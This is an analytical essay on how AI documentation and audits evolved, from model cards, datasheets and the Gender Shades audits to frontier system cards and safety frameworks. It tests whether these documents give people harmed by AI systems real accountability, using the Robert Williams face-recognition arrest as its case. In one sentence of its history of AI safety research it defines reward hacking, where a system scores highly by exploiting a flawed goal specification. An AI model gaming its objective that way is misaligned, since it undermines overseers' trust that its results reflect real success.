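# AI documentation and audits: from public accountability to risk assurance

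## The documents, the people behind them, and the claim about their change

AI documentation is the written material that developers and outside examiners produce about a dataset, a trained model or a finished product so that other people can judge it. Audits are structured examinations of a system or an organisation against a standard, and they usually end in a document too. Most of the formats in use today date from 2018 or slightly later, when researchers who studied discrimination by automated systems began to propose them. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) now publish much longer papers that devote considerable space to severe risks. Some critics think these newer documents replaced the older ones, and that people harmed by AI systems are worse off as a result.

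### From datasheets to safety cases

In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset record why and how they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the name and the practice from electronics, where even a capacitor comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. The paper's first version circulated in 2018.

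A model card is the counterpart for a trained model, a document that a developer publishes with the model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), all but one of them at Google, described the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They wanted each card to be one to two pages long and to include disaggregated evaluation, which means separate test results for each group of people instead of one average. Many similar proposals appeared. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 of them from 2018 to 2023 and found that 41% dealt with data, 37% with models and 19% with whole systems.

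Journalists and academics outside the companies were the first to audit algorithms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out one such external audit, testing three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but got up to 33% of darker-skinned women wrong. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a procedure for internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out before launch. They reasoned that outsiders can usually see only a model's outputs, and only after its public release. The group of people doing this work was still small. Five of the nine people who wrote the audit paper had also worked on the model card paper, and Gebru contributed to both papers, the datasheets and the test of the gender programs.

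A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model or product, describing its properties, tests, risks and safeguards. Many people now use the term interchangeably with "model card". Early system cards had little in common. In February 2022, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* introduced a pilot that explained to ordinary users how Instagram ranks the posts in their feed. That April, OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL·E 2. A link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the file was already named "system-card".

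The long form came in March 2023, when OpenAI attached the *GPT-4 System Card* to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes its language model GPT-4. The card runs to thirty pages before its references. In a footnote, OpenAI credits the 2019 model card paper, Meta's system card and the DALL·E 2 document as inspiration. The card lists "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" (stereotyping, unfair distribution, and products that work worse for some groups) alongside risks such as weapons proliferation and cybersecurity.

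The same year, developers began publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if those capabilities appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Around then, researchers also began to adapt the safety case to advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms had asked for safety cases long before.

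In 2025 California and New York enacted laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The following January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors with access to confidential material should check frontier developers' claims about safety and security. They want audits to provide assurance, meaning a reasoned statement, often by a third party, that gives its intended readers justified confidence that a company meets stated requirements. They say AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers need this assurance.

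### Two research communities

Broadly, the early formats came out of AI ethics and the later ones out of AI safety. Both fields have older roots, but according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) they took definite shape from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use.

AI ethics and fairness research studies harms that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018. The model card paper and the internal audit paper appeared at FAccT, then called FAT*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system treats people badly, researchers in this tradition tend to look for the cause in the surrounding institutions and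 the inequalities they perpetuate, and they distrust remedies that only improve the code.

The AI safety research that shapes frontier companies' policies is about severe misuse and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller begin the field's history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI far more intelligent than humans could threaten human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into a technical agenda that included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers specified the goal. Researchers in this tradition usually trace the problem to a badly specified objective. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and companies and research groups release much of its newest work as preprints and blog posts.

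The two fields are quite separate by co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their vocabulary, and found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people of the same category. But in the same data, 51% of authors with at least two papers fell into neither pure category, because their papers used terms from both fields. This figure may overstate the overlap, since a single stray keyword was enough to put an author in the mixed group. It still suggests that the fields are not sharply divided.

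Papers in the two fields also rarely engage with the other field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they did so, and classed 95.4% as "disengagement". It describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but the scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest mark, and most research papers on any subject don't mention disputes with neighbouring fields. Only 32 papers counted as radical confrontation. The paper also found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which are roughly the concerns of documentation.

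AI safety research also covers problems other than catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier review by the same pair (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covered 383 papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are ordinary engineering problems in current systems. Some of that breadth comes from the search, which included any AI paper with a word beginning with "robust". The review is still a useful warning against assuming that "safety" refers only to catastrophe. Companies have drawn on both traditions for a single document. For the GPT-4 card, OpenAI recruited more than fifty outside experts, and its list of their specialities starts with fairness and alignment research.

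### The claim, taken apart

The most recent full statement of the complaint is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute. *Whose Safety?* argues that AI safety has drawn political and research attention away from harms the public suffers now and towards threats that its proponents call existential. It also criticises company safety frameworks. These share a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and most have no threshold that obliges a company to act when a model works worse for Black users.

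Silva is writing about a whole field, with frameworks as one exhibit. Applied to documentation in particular, the complaint becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The researchers who designed the early documents built them for contestation, so that an affected person could challenge a system, or a decision made with it, before someone able to change the outcome.
2. Companies now write their documents for regulators, customers, investors and insurers.
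3. The contents have moved from harms to particular groups of people to catastrophic risk, that is, mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI.
4. People whom AI systems harm have lost accountability because of these changes. Accountability here is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

Each of the four claims can be true or false without the others, even though they make a good story in that order.

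The way people use AI documentation can differ from what its designers intended. Mitchell and colleagues may have meant their cards for people with a grievance, but if hardly any of those people used them, there was little accountability to lose. On the other hand, a lawyer may use an error table that a company wrote for software engineers, and her client loses something when the table disappears. In the review by Arnold and colleagues, developers make up 61% of the intended audience of documentation proposals and end users 11%. Those figures help show whom the designers were writing for, but not whether a harmed person is worse off in 2026.

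Readers and contents can also change separately. A company could give a regulator only error rates by race and sex, which would be old contents for a new reader, or it could publish a report on biological weapons for the general public. We therefore can't infer from evidence that insurers now read system cards that the tables on group harms have gone, or work out who the readers are by counting pages in the weapons chapters.

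The premise about lost accountability is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing both that people had accountability to lose and that changes in the documents caused the loss. People may have lost accountability for unrelated reasons, such as a court ruling, or gained it through new law while the documents got worse. Still, there is decent reason to expect some connection. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, argues that documentation supports accountability but also limits its scope by emphasizing some risks and people and downplaying others. A harm that the document omits is presumably harder to raise. How much harder is an empirical question, and the answer will depend on whether the person can get the same facts elsewhere.

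Critics often add to these four the charge of ethics-washing, which means using the language or procedures of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without a matching change in conduct. This charge is logically separate from the others, because a company could be entirely sincere about its system card and still offer a harmed person nothing.

Saying that the newer documents replaced the older ones is a much stronger claim than saying that they were added to them. The two example cards in the 2019 paper described a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, and a report on GPT-4 is not a later edition of either. Replacement would mean that makers of products such as smile detectors and hiring software stopped documenting how those products treat different groups, or that a developer that used to publish such results dropped them in favour of something else. If the older kind of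 document continued, or was never common, while a new kind of report developed for a new kind of model, then "added" is the right word.

Silva's own figures on research papers show how easily faster growth in safety research can be mistaken for displacement of ethics research. From 2020 to 2025, the number of papers accepted at FAccT and AIES rose from 138 to 444, and their share of all papers in the sample stayed at about 2%. By that measure, research on AI ethics roughly tripled. Safety research grew much faster, rising from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers at ten leading conferences and overtaking ethics papers.

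Defenders of the stronger verb can reply with what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Talent, funding and attention are finite, so work on improbable catastrophes leaves less for people whom AI already harms, even if nobody cancels anything. On this view, an addition on paper can be a replacement in practice. The reply may be right, but establishing it would take evidence about where the staff, the money and the regulators' time went, and where they would have gone otherwise. A comparison of old and new documents can't provide that evidence.

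## Accountability: what a harmed person needs, and what a document can supply

Whether harmed people have lost accountability depends on what the word means, and most people use it as vague praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the European Union, but the narrower sense he proposed works for companies too.

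In his definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a single journalist. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these elements doesn't count as accountability.

The definition requires an explanation to a particular forum, so publishing information for the general public isn't enough. That seems to exclude a model card that a company posts online and never discusses again. The obligation to explain can be informal, however, or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be as mild as bad publicity. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone still counts as a forum, because a parliament may act on the ombudsman's findings. An actor that gives a convincing account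 and goes unpunished has still answered for its conduct.

Organisations usually answer to several forums at once, each with different demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A developer may answer closely to its insurers, who want assurance that it has its risks under control, and not at all to the people its product misidentifies. Bovens also describes a problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell which of them should answer for it.

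A harmed person needs a forum that will take up her complaint and a way to prompt it to act, since she is rarely the forum herself.

### Transparency, explanation, liability and contestation

Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a system or an organisation. A software vendor can publish its product's error rates but ignore every letter about them. An explanation gives the reasons for something, usually a single decision. A bank may tell an applicant that its software rejected her because of her short credit history, but give her nobody to argue with. Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. A carmaker that pays an injured pedestrian under a confidential settlement may never say why the car failed to brake. Contestation means challenging a decision. A delivery driver locked out of his app may appeal and get his account back within the hour, without learning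 what went wrong and without anyone at the company having to answer for it.

Accountability can also leave the harmed person with nothing. A parliamentary committee might question a minister in private about a faulty benefits algorithm and force a resignation, while the people who lost their benefits are neither informed nor compensated. They would probably have preferred to get the decision reversed or their money back. The forums that matter most to a harmed person are therefore those that can order such remedies, or at least press for them.

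### Why disclosure isn't enough

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) argued in *Seeing without Knowing* that seeing inside a system does not by itself make anyone answer for it. Disclosure works only if somebody with power acts on what it reveals. Otherwise, an organisation can disclose a great deal and carry on as before. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and decide what to do about it. An organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among thousands of unimportant ones. And a person who reads the code may still not understand the system, because its behaviour depends on the people and institutions around the software, and changes over time. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine that whole arrangement than only the software.

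Disclosure is usually defended as a precondition for accountability. Bovens, who also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites for it, because they may give forums the information they need. He seems right that forums need information, but it doesn't follow that the public needs it too. A court can force a company to hand over files it never published, and an auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement. Accountability can therefore be strong even when public documentation is poor. Publication matters most before any forum is involved, when a person is still working out whether she has a complaint.

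### From harm to remedy

Getting from a harm to a remedy takes roughly six steps. Three kinds of material can help: a document about the model in general, such as a model card; a record of the decision about one person, showing what the system received and returned; and an audit by outsiders.

| Step | Model-level document | Record of the individual decision | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning that a system was used | Almost nothing, unless the person already knows the system's name | Names the system, if the person gets to see the record | Can reveal which organisations use a system, but rarely on whom |
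| 2. Learning that it erred | Shows that errors happen, not that one happened here | Lets the person compare input and output with the facts | Can find the error if the auditors reopen individual cases |
| 3. Linking the error to a known property of the system | Error rates by group and condition; uses the developer warns against | Shows whether the conditions of use were ones the developer warned against | Independent error rates, including ones the developer never measured |
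| 4. Having standing (a legal right to complain) and a channel | At most a contact address | Proof that the decision concerned this person; sometimes the address of an appeals office | Nothing directly, though publicity may attract lawyers |
| 5. Reaching a body with power | Background evidence | Evidence of what happened | Can go straight to a regulator |
| 6. Obtaining a remedy | Evidence that someone should have known of the flaw | Evidence that the decision caused the loss | Evidence of a pattern, and later a check on whether conduct changed |

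A model-level document helps a harmed person least at the start, when they may not know that a model was involved. If a program rejects someone's job application and the employer never mentions the program, the applicant has no reason to look for its model card.

It helps most at the third step, but an error rate describes a group. Suppose a face-recognition program falsely matches one Black man in a thousand and one white man in ten thousand. A Black man it matches can use those rates to show that he faced ten times a white man's risk of a false match, but he needs the record of his own case to show that his match was false.

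Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model might use its card "to pursue remedies". For contact, their format suggests an email address for further information. That address belongs to the developer, who has no obligation to reply and often didn't make the decision that affected the person. An employer, a landlord or a police force usually made it.

### Robert Williams

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit illustrates all six steps. He was the first person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face-recognition match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that helped represent him. Much of the detail comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives his side of a case that was settled before trial.

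In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop. Five months later a Detroit detective had the Michigan State Police run a face-recognition search on a dark, blurred still from the security video. The search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Williams, who is Black. His current licence photo was also on file but did not come up as a likely match. The police report with the result carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the legal ground police need for an arrest. The report gave no confidence score and none of the other possible matches.

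A second detective then arranged a photo lineup for a security consultant who had seen the incident only on video and already knew about the match. She picked Williams. The detective wrote in his request for an arrest warrant that facial recognition "came back with a hit". According to the ACLU, he left out the poor quality of the image, the expired photo and the fact that the consultant wasn't an eyewitness. A magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019. The next month Detroit restricted face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, but it did not review older cases, so the shoplifting warrant stayed in force. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about thirty hours in custody.

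Williams took the first two steps during his interrogation, largely by luck. An officer showed him a still from the video, and Williams held it up next to his own face. The officers then turned over the sheet that paired the still with his licence photo. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reported that an officer conceded "the computer must have gotten it wrong". If the officers hadn't turned over the sheet, Williams might not have learned about the software for a long time. Two weeks later, prosecutors dropped the charge but kept the right to charge him again. Nobody told him that they had dropped it because of a false match.

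His lawyers had plenty of material for the third step, though the complaint cites no model card. It cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 paper and a larger test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published three weeks before the arrest. DataWorks, the company that supplied the search software to both police forces, recommended algorithms from two other firms, Rank One and NEC. According to the ACLU, Rank One's algorithms misidentified Black people at far higher rates than white people in the NIST test. NEC had not submitted its algorithms for that part of the test. The lawyers also used as evidence a warning that DataWorks had written for the customer that harmed him. In its bid for the Detroit contract, the company said that some photos may be "unsearchable" without enough correction for angle and lighting.

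This evidence had gaps. NIST used only good photographs, so its figures don't show how the algorithms perform on a dim picture from an overhead camera. The complaint does not establish whose algorithm produced the match, and a difference between groups can't prove that race caused this error. The Daily Herald reported in 2020 that Rank One defended its accuracy and objected to the way police had used the technology.

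Detroit's police chief at the time more or less agreed on the second point. At a public meeting of the city's Board of Police Commissioners in July 2020, he called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Better documentation of the model would probably not have prevented the arrest, since the detective already had a sheet stating that the match was not grounds for one. This is consistent with Ananny and Crawford's argument. But Williams's lawyers later used the warning to argue that the detective had expressed more confidence in the match than he could justify.

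Williams took longer to find a channel. The first few lawyers he approached about the criminal charge showed little interest in his case and wanted large fees. In April 2021 the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic sued on his behalf, mainly under a federal statute that lets people sue local governments and their officers for violating constitutional rights. He could use that statute because the police had harmed him. A tenant wrongly rejected by a private landlord's software would have needed a different law. The number of parties involved was also a difficulty. One company supplied the program and another the algorithm, the state police ran the search, city detectives arranged a lineup and requested a warrant, and a magistrate approved it. The lawyers sued the city, its police chief and the second detective, but not the software companies.

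The lawsuit let Williams and his lawyers question people who did not want to answer. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Williams v. City of Detroit*, they asked the court in April 2022 to compel the city to produce evidence, and a judge granted the motion that June. A year later they asked for sanctions, saying the city had failed to produce a properly prepared witness.

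The settlement came in June 2024, almost four and a half years after the arrest. The court can enforce it for four years under the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Detroit admitted no liability. The public copy omits the payment, which was $300,000 according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

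Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a lineup; they also need independent evidence. They must attach the lead report to any warrant request for the person it names. The report or an accompanying form must show the picture they searched with, any changes they made to it and any features that could make the result unreliable. A magistrate can now see most of the information that, according to the complaint, the detective left out in 2019. The department also reports its use of the technology to the Board of Police Commissioners every week.

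Williams had at first wanted an apology and a change of policy, and he and the ACLU got some but not all of what they hoped for, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The complaint had also asked that magistrates see the algorithm's error rates by race and gender, and that police stop using the technology while those rates differed materially by race. The new rules contain no such ban, and they require disclosure of the quality of the image and the age of the photos but not of error rates by group. The parties thus adopted a fuller record of the individual decision but left out disaggregated evaluation, which a model card would have supplied.

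The settlement also required the department to audit its cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face-recognition lead. If the auditors find no independent evidence in a case, the department must notify the prosecutor. The agreement doesn't require it to notify the person it arrested, who may still be unable to get past the first step.

Detroit police have since used facial recognition far less. They ran 28 searches in 2024, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down*. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, and attributes the drop partly to the settlement. That implies about a hundred searches in 2023. At that rate the police would have reached 28 by mid-April 2024, so the decline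 probably began before the settlement took effect.

### Who can question, with what information, and with what consequence

Bovens's definition and the Williams case together suggest testing any document or audit meant to help harmed people by asking who can question the company or agency, what information they would have, and what consequences could follow.

The first question is whether the organisation has to reply to someone, either the harmed person or a body acting on her complaint. An email address isn't enough if the company can ignore the email. The second covers records of individual decisions as well as documents about the model, and people must be able to get them in time to use them. The third requires only a possible consequence, such as a corrected decision, a payment, a fine or a change in the rules.

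On the night of his arrest, Williams did not know that software had picked him out, and he had no way to make anyone answer him. Two and a half years later, the documents about the software had changed little, but his lawyers could question city officials under oath, using records that a judge had ordered the city to produce, in a court that could award damages.

The answers also depend on who is asking. An investor who receives an audit report on a company may be able to question its directors, and she can sell her shares if she dislikes what she hears. A person wrongly flagged by the same company's software may have no right to see the report, nobody to question and no leverage over the company.

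## What early model cards, datasheets and bias audits were built to do

Model cards and datasheets seem to have been designed only partly to help people challenge AI systems. The papers that introduced them both include people harmed by AI among the intended readers, but both formats do more for the people who build and buy the technology. Most of the public pressure on AI companies in those years came from journalists, campaigners and academics who tested the systems themselves.

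### What goes on a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections and filled in two example cards. One describes a small model that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer should write | What the smile-detector card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, licence, contact address | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
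| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding happy snaps; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting not tested |
| Metrics | Measures of error and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates, including false positives and false negatives |
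| Evaluation data | The test data, why the developer chose it and how they prepared it | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who would suffer them, steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
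| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests and further advice | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or female |

The quantitative analyses matter most. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish disaggregated results, which are broken down by group, and intersectional results, which cover combinations such as older women. They explain why with the case of Emma DeGraffenreid and others, who in 1976 failed to convince a court that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Looking at women and Black people separately hid that a Black woman had no chance of a job there.

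The main illustration in Mitchell and colleagues' paper supports the first premise: a plaintiff lost because a court looked at the wrong categories. The paper's passage on error rates also supports it. People who run a surveillance system may care most that it misses nobody, while the people it watches would rather not be flagged by mistake. The paper recommends that developers publish the rates of both kinds of error and explain which kind they tried harder to avoid.

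"Model Cards for Model Reporting", however, interprets its own test results mostly for product teams. Many of the older men whom its smile detector labelled as smiling were not smiling, and this error was much rarer in other groups. The paper concludes that the model may not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

The other example is a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores online comments for toxicity. The testers inserted words for different identities into template sentences and compared the scores. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. Some users had already encountered the problem in version 1. According to the paper, a card at launch might have helped the team find such biases earlier. Here too the card benefits the developer, though it also includes a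 warning that the classifier is not intended for fully automated moderation. Someone whose comment a forum had deleted automatically could quote that warning to the forum's owners if she knew which classifier they used.

### Seven kinds of reader

Mitchell and colleagues name seven audiences for a model card: AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations considering adopting a model, individuals who know some machine learning, and "impacted individuals". This last group may use a card to understand a model better or to pursue remedies.

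The paper does not rank the audiences it lists, so their order proves little. What each audience can do with a card matters more. A developer can compare two models, and an organisation can decide against buying one, without anyone's permission. An affected person who wants a remedy needs a body that will hear her complaint, and the paper does not explain how a card would help her get that hearing.

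"Model Cards for Model Reporting" addresses the problem that people who want to use a model can't tell beforehand how it will treat different groups. With good cards, they could choose a fairer model or drop the idea, and fewer people would suffer harm. This would protect even people who never read a model card. The plan is sensible, since most people would probably rather avoid a wrongful arrest than have good evidence about one afterwards. But it is meant to prevent harm, not to help people contest it when prevention fails.

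Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They therefore wanted other checks alongside the cards, such as third-party audits. They also allowed companies to withhold proprietary information. The training data entry in the toxicity card begins with the word "proprietary", followed by a short description of the sources. They left the question of how different readers would understand and use the cards to later research.

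### Datasheets and the people in the data

Gebru and colleagues state their priorities more explicitly, naming dataset creators and dataset users as the two key groups. They want creators to think carefully about what they are doing as they answer the questions, so they oppose filling in datasheets automatically. They want users to learn enough to decide whether a dataset suits their purpose. They also say datasheets "may be valuable" to policymakers, consumer advocates, people whose data the set contains and communities that a resulting model might affect. In 2021 they added investigative journalists to this list.

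A datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset from the reasons for making it to its maintenance. Several would interest a person who finds her photograph in a collection of faces, such as whether the creators told people they were collecting their data, whether those people consented, and whether they can withdraw their consent. A creator who offers no way to withdraw can say so and still complete the datasheet correctly, because completing it requires only disclosing the problem.

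Gebru and colleagues spent about two years revising the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. After a team of lawyers reviewed the questions, the researchers removed those that asked directly about regulatory compliance and added factual ones, so that creators wouldn't have to make legal judgements, which few engineers can make reliably. The change also presumably made companies more comfortable with the form. Someone using a datasheet to support a complaint would still have to make the legal argument herself, and she couldn't treat the answers as established fact, because the paper says that datasheets are not meant to verify what a dataset contains.

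### Outside audits that named companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of the period, tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) without using model cards. The companies' documentation didn't even make clear whether "gender" meant gender identity or biological sex.

Existing test sets were a poor basis for comparing groups because most of the people in them had lighter skin, about 80% and 86% in the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. They built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. The classifiers' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned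 women (the datasheet paper gives 33%) but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The photographs were well lit and the people faced the camera, so the difference did not come from difficult pictures like those police often use.

The researchers planned the publicity carefully. In December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name any of them. They published the names the following February, with a video and a website, and *The New York Times* covered the findings. Security researchers use a similar procedure when they find a software flaw, giving the maker some time to respond before they tell the public. Naming three competitors together also gave each company reason to worry that another would fix the problem first.

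In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to find out what had happened since the first audit, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
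|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy also improved.

The last two rows can't serve as a control group, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The three named companies might also have improved their products without the audit, since developers retrain models all the time. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for the group that the audit had singled out. The audit very probably contributed to the improvement, but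 we can't tell how much.

The gains may also be less general than the table suggests. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the 2018 paper described the set well enough for others to rebuild it, so a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The rates differed because IBM counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

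Guessing gender is also a different task from recognising a face. In the NIST test that Robert Williams's lawyers cited, which came out after these improvements, many algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person produced ten to a hundred times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM's attempt to remedy the problem also did some harm, because it built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

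As a form of accountability, the audit differed from a model card in that outsiders chose the questions and published the answers, and companies faced bad publicity if they ignored them. Misclassified women did not have to bring complaints themselves, but they also got no remedy, because the auditors aimed to change products.

### Audits for the company's own use

In the internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company checks its AI systems against its own AI principles. They concede that critics find such principles vague and of little use for accountability, but argue that the principles will have to do until better standards exist.

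Much of the method comes from industries where failures can kill people. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to list the foreseeable ways a design could fail and decide how to prevent each one. Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, a running record of how they developed and checked a product. Raji and colleagues wanted to apply similar routines to ethical risks, in a process they call "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". An audit could lead the company to abandon a product, which most outside critics do not achieve.

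The auditors report mainly to others inside the company. Raji and colleagues presented internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny and hoped that third parties could use some of the paperwork. But the company sets the standard, employs the auditors and receives the findings, so someone the product later harms may never learn about the audit.

Early work on AI documentation and audits included risk assurance as well as public accountability, so documents for risk managers did not simply come after documents for the public. The researchers who worked on both the model card and the internal audit seem to have seen no conflict between informing outsiders and helping a company control its own risks.

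### What developers wrote on their cards

Documentation in practice fell well short of what the papers proposed. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to attach model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. About 43% of the models (32,111) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

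The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. They found training information in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for a whole dataset, without the disaggregated results that were the main point of the 2019 format.

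Many developers used the limitations section for disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". Among the hundred most popular models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. A disclaimer can help a harmed person show that someone ignored a warning, as in the Williams case, but it also helps the developer shift blame to others.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a good card affects a model's use. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. In a batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% over the next three weeks, while downloads of similar models without new cards did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, the new cards made no clear difference. The Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect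 in this larger batch, but the result still leaves the evidence weak. Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's success, since a good card should sometimes lead people not to download an unsuitable model.

Newer counts vary enormously:

- *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 500 cards. Details on bias, risks and limitations were missing from 96% of them, and out-of-scope uses from 99%.
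- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards of varied types. More than 90% described the model's architecture and about 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially.
- Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Information on limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing.
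- *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 cards of popular models, of which 12 had material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

Most of this variation probably comes from which models were chosen and how their cards were checked. Popular models have better cards. A keyword search counts a single sentence where a human inspector might want real detail, and an automatic tool can miss text that is there. It would be a mistake to read the numbers as a trend, but they give little reason to think that the gaps of 2022 have closed across the site.

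Hugging Face is also a library for developers, so these counts are a poor guide to the software that employers, landlords and police forces buy. A tenant-screening company, for example, may never publish a model there.

### Which audits changed something

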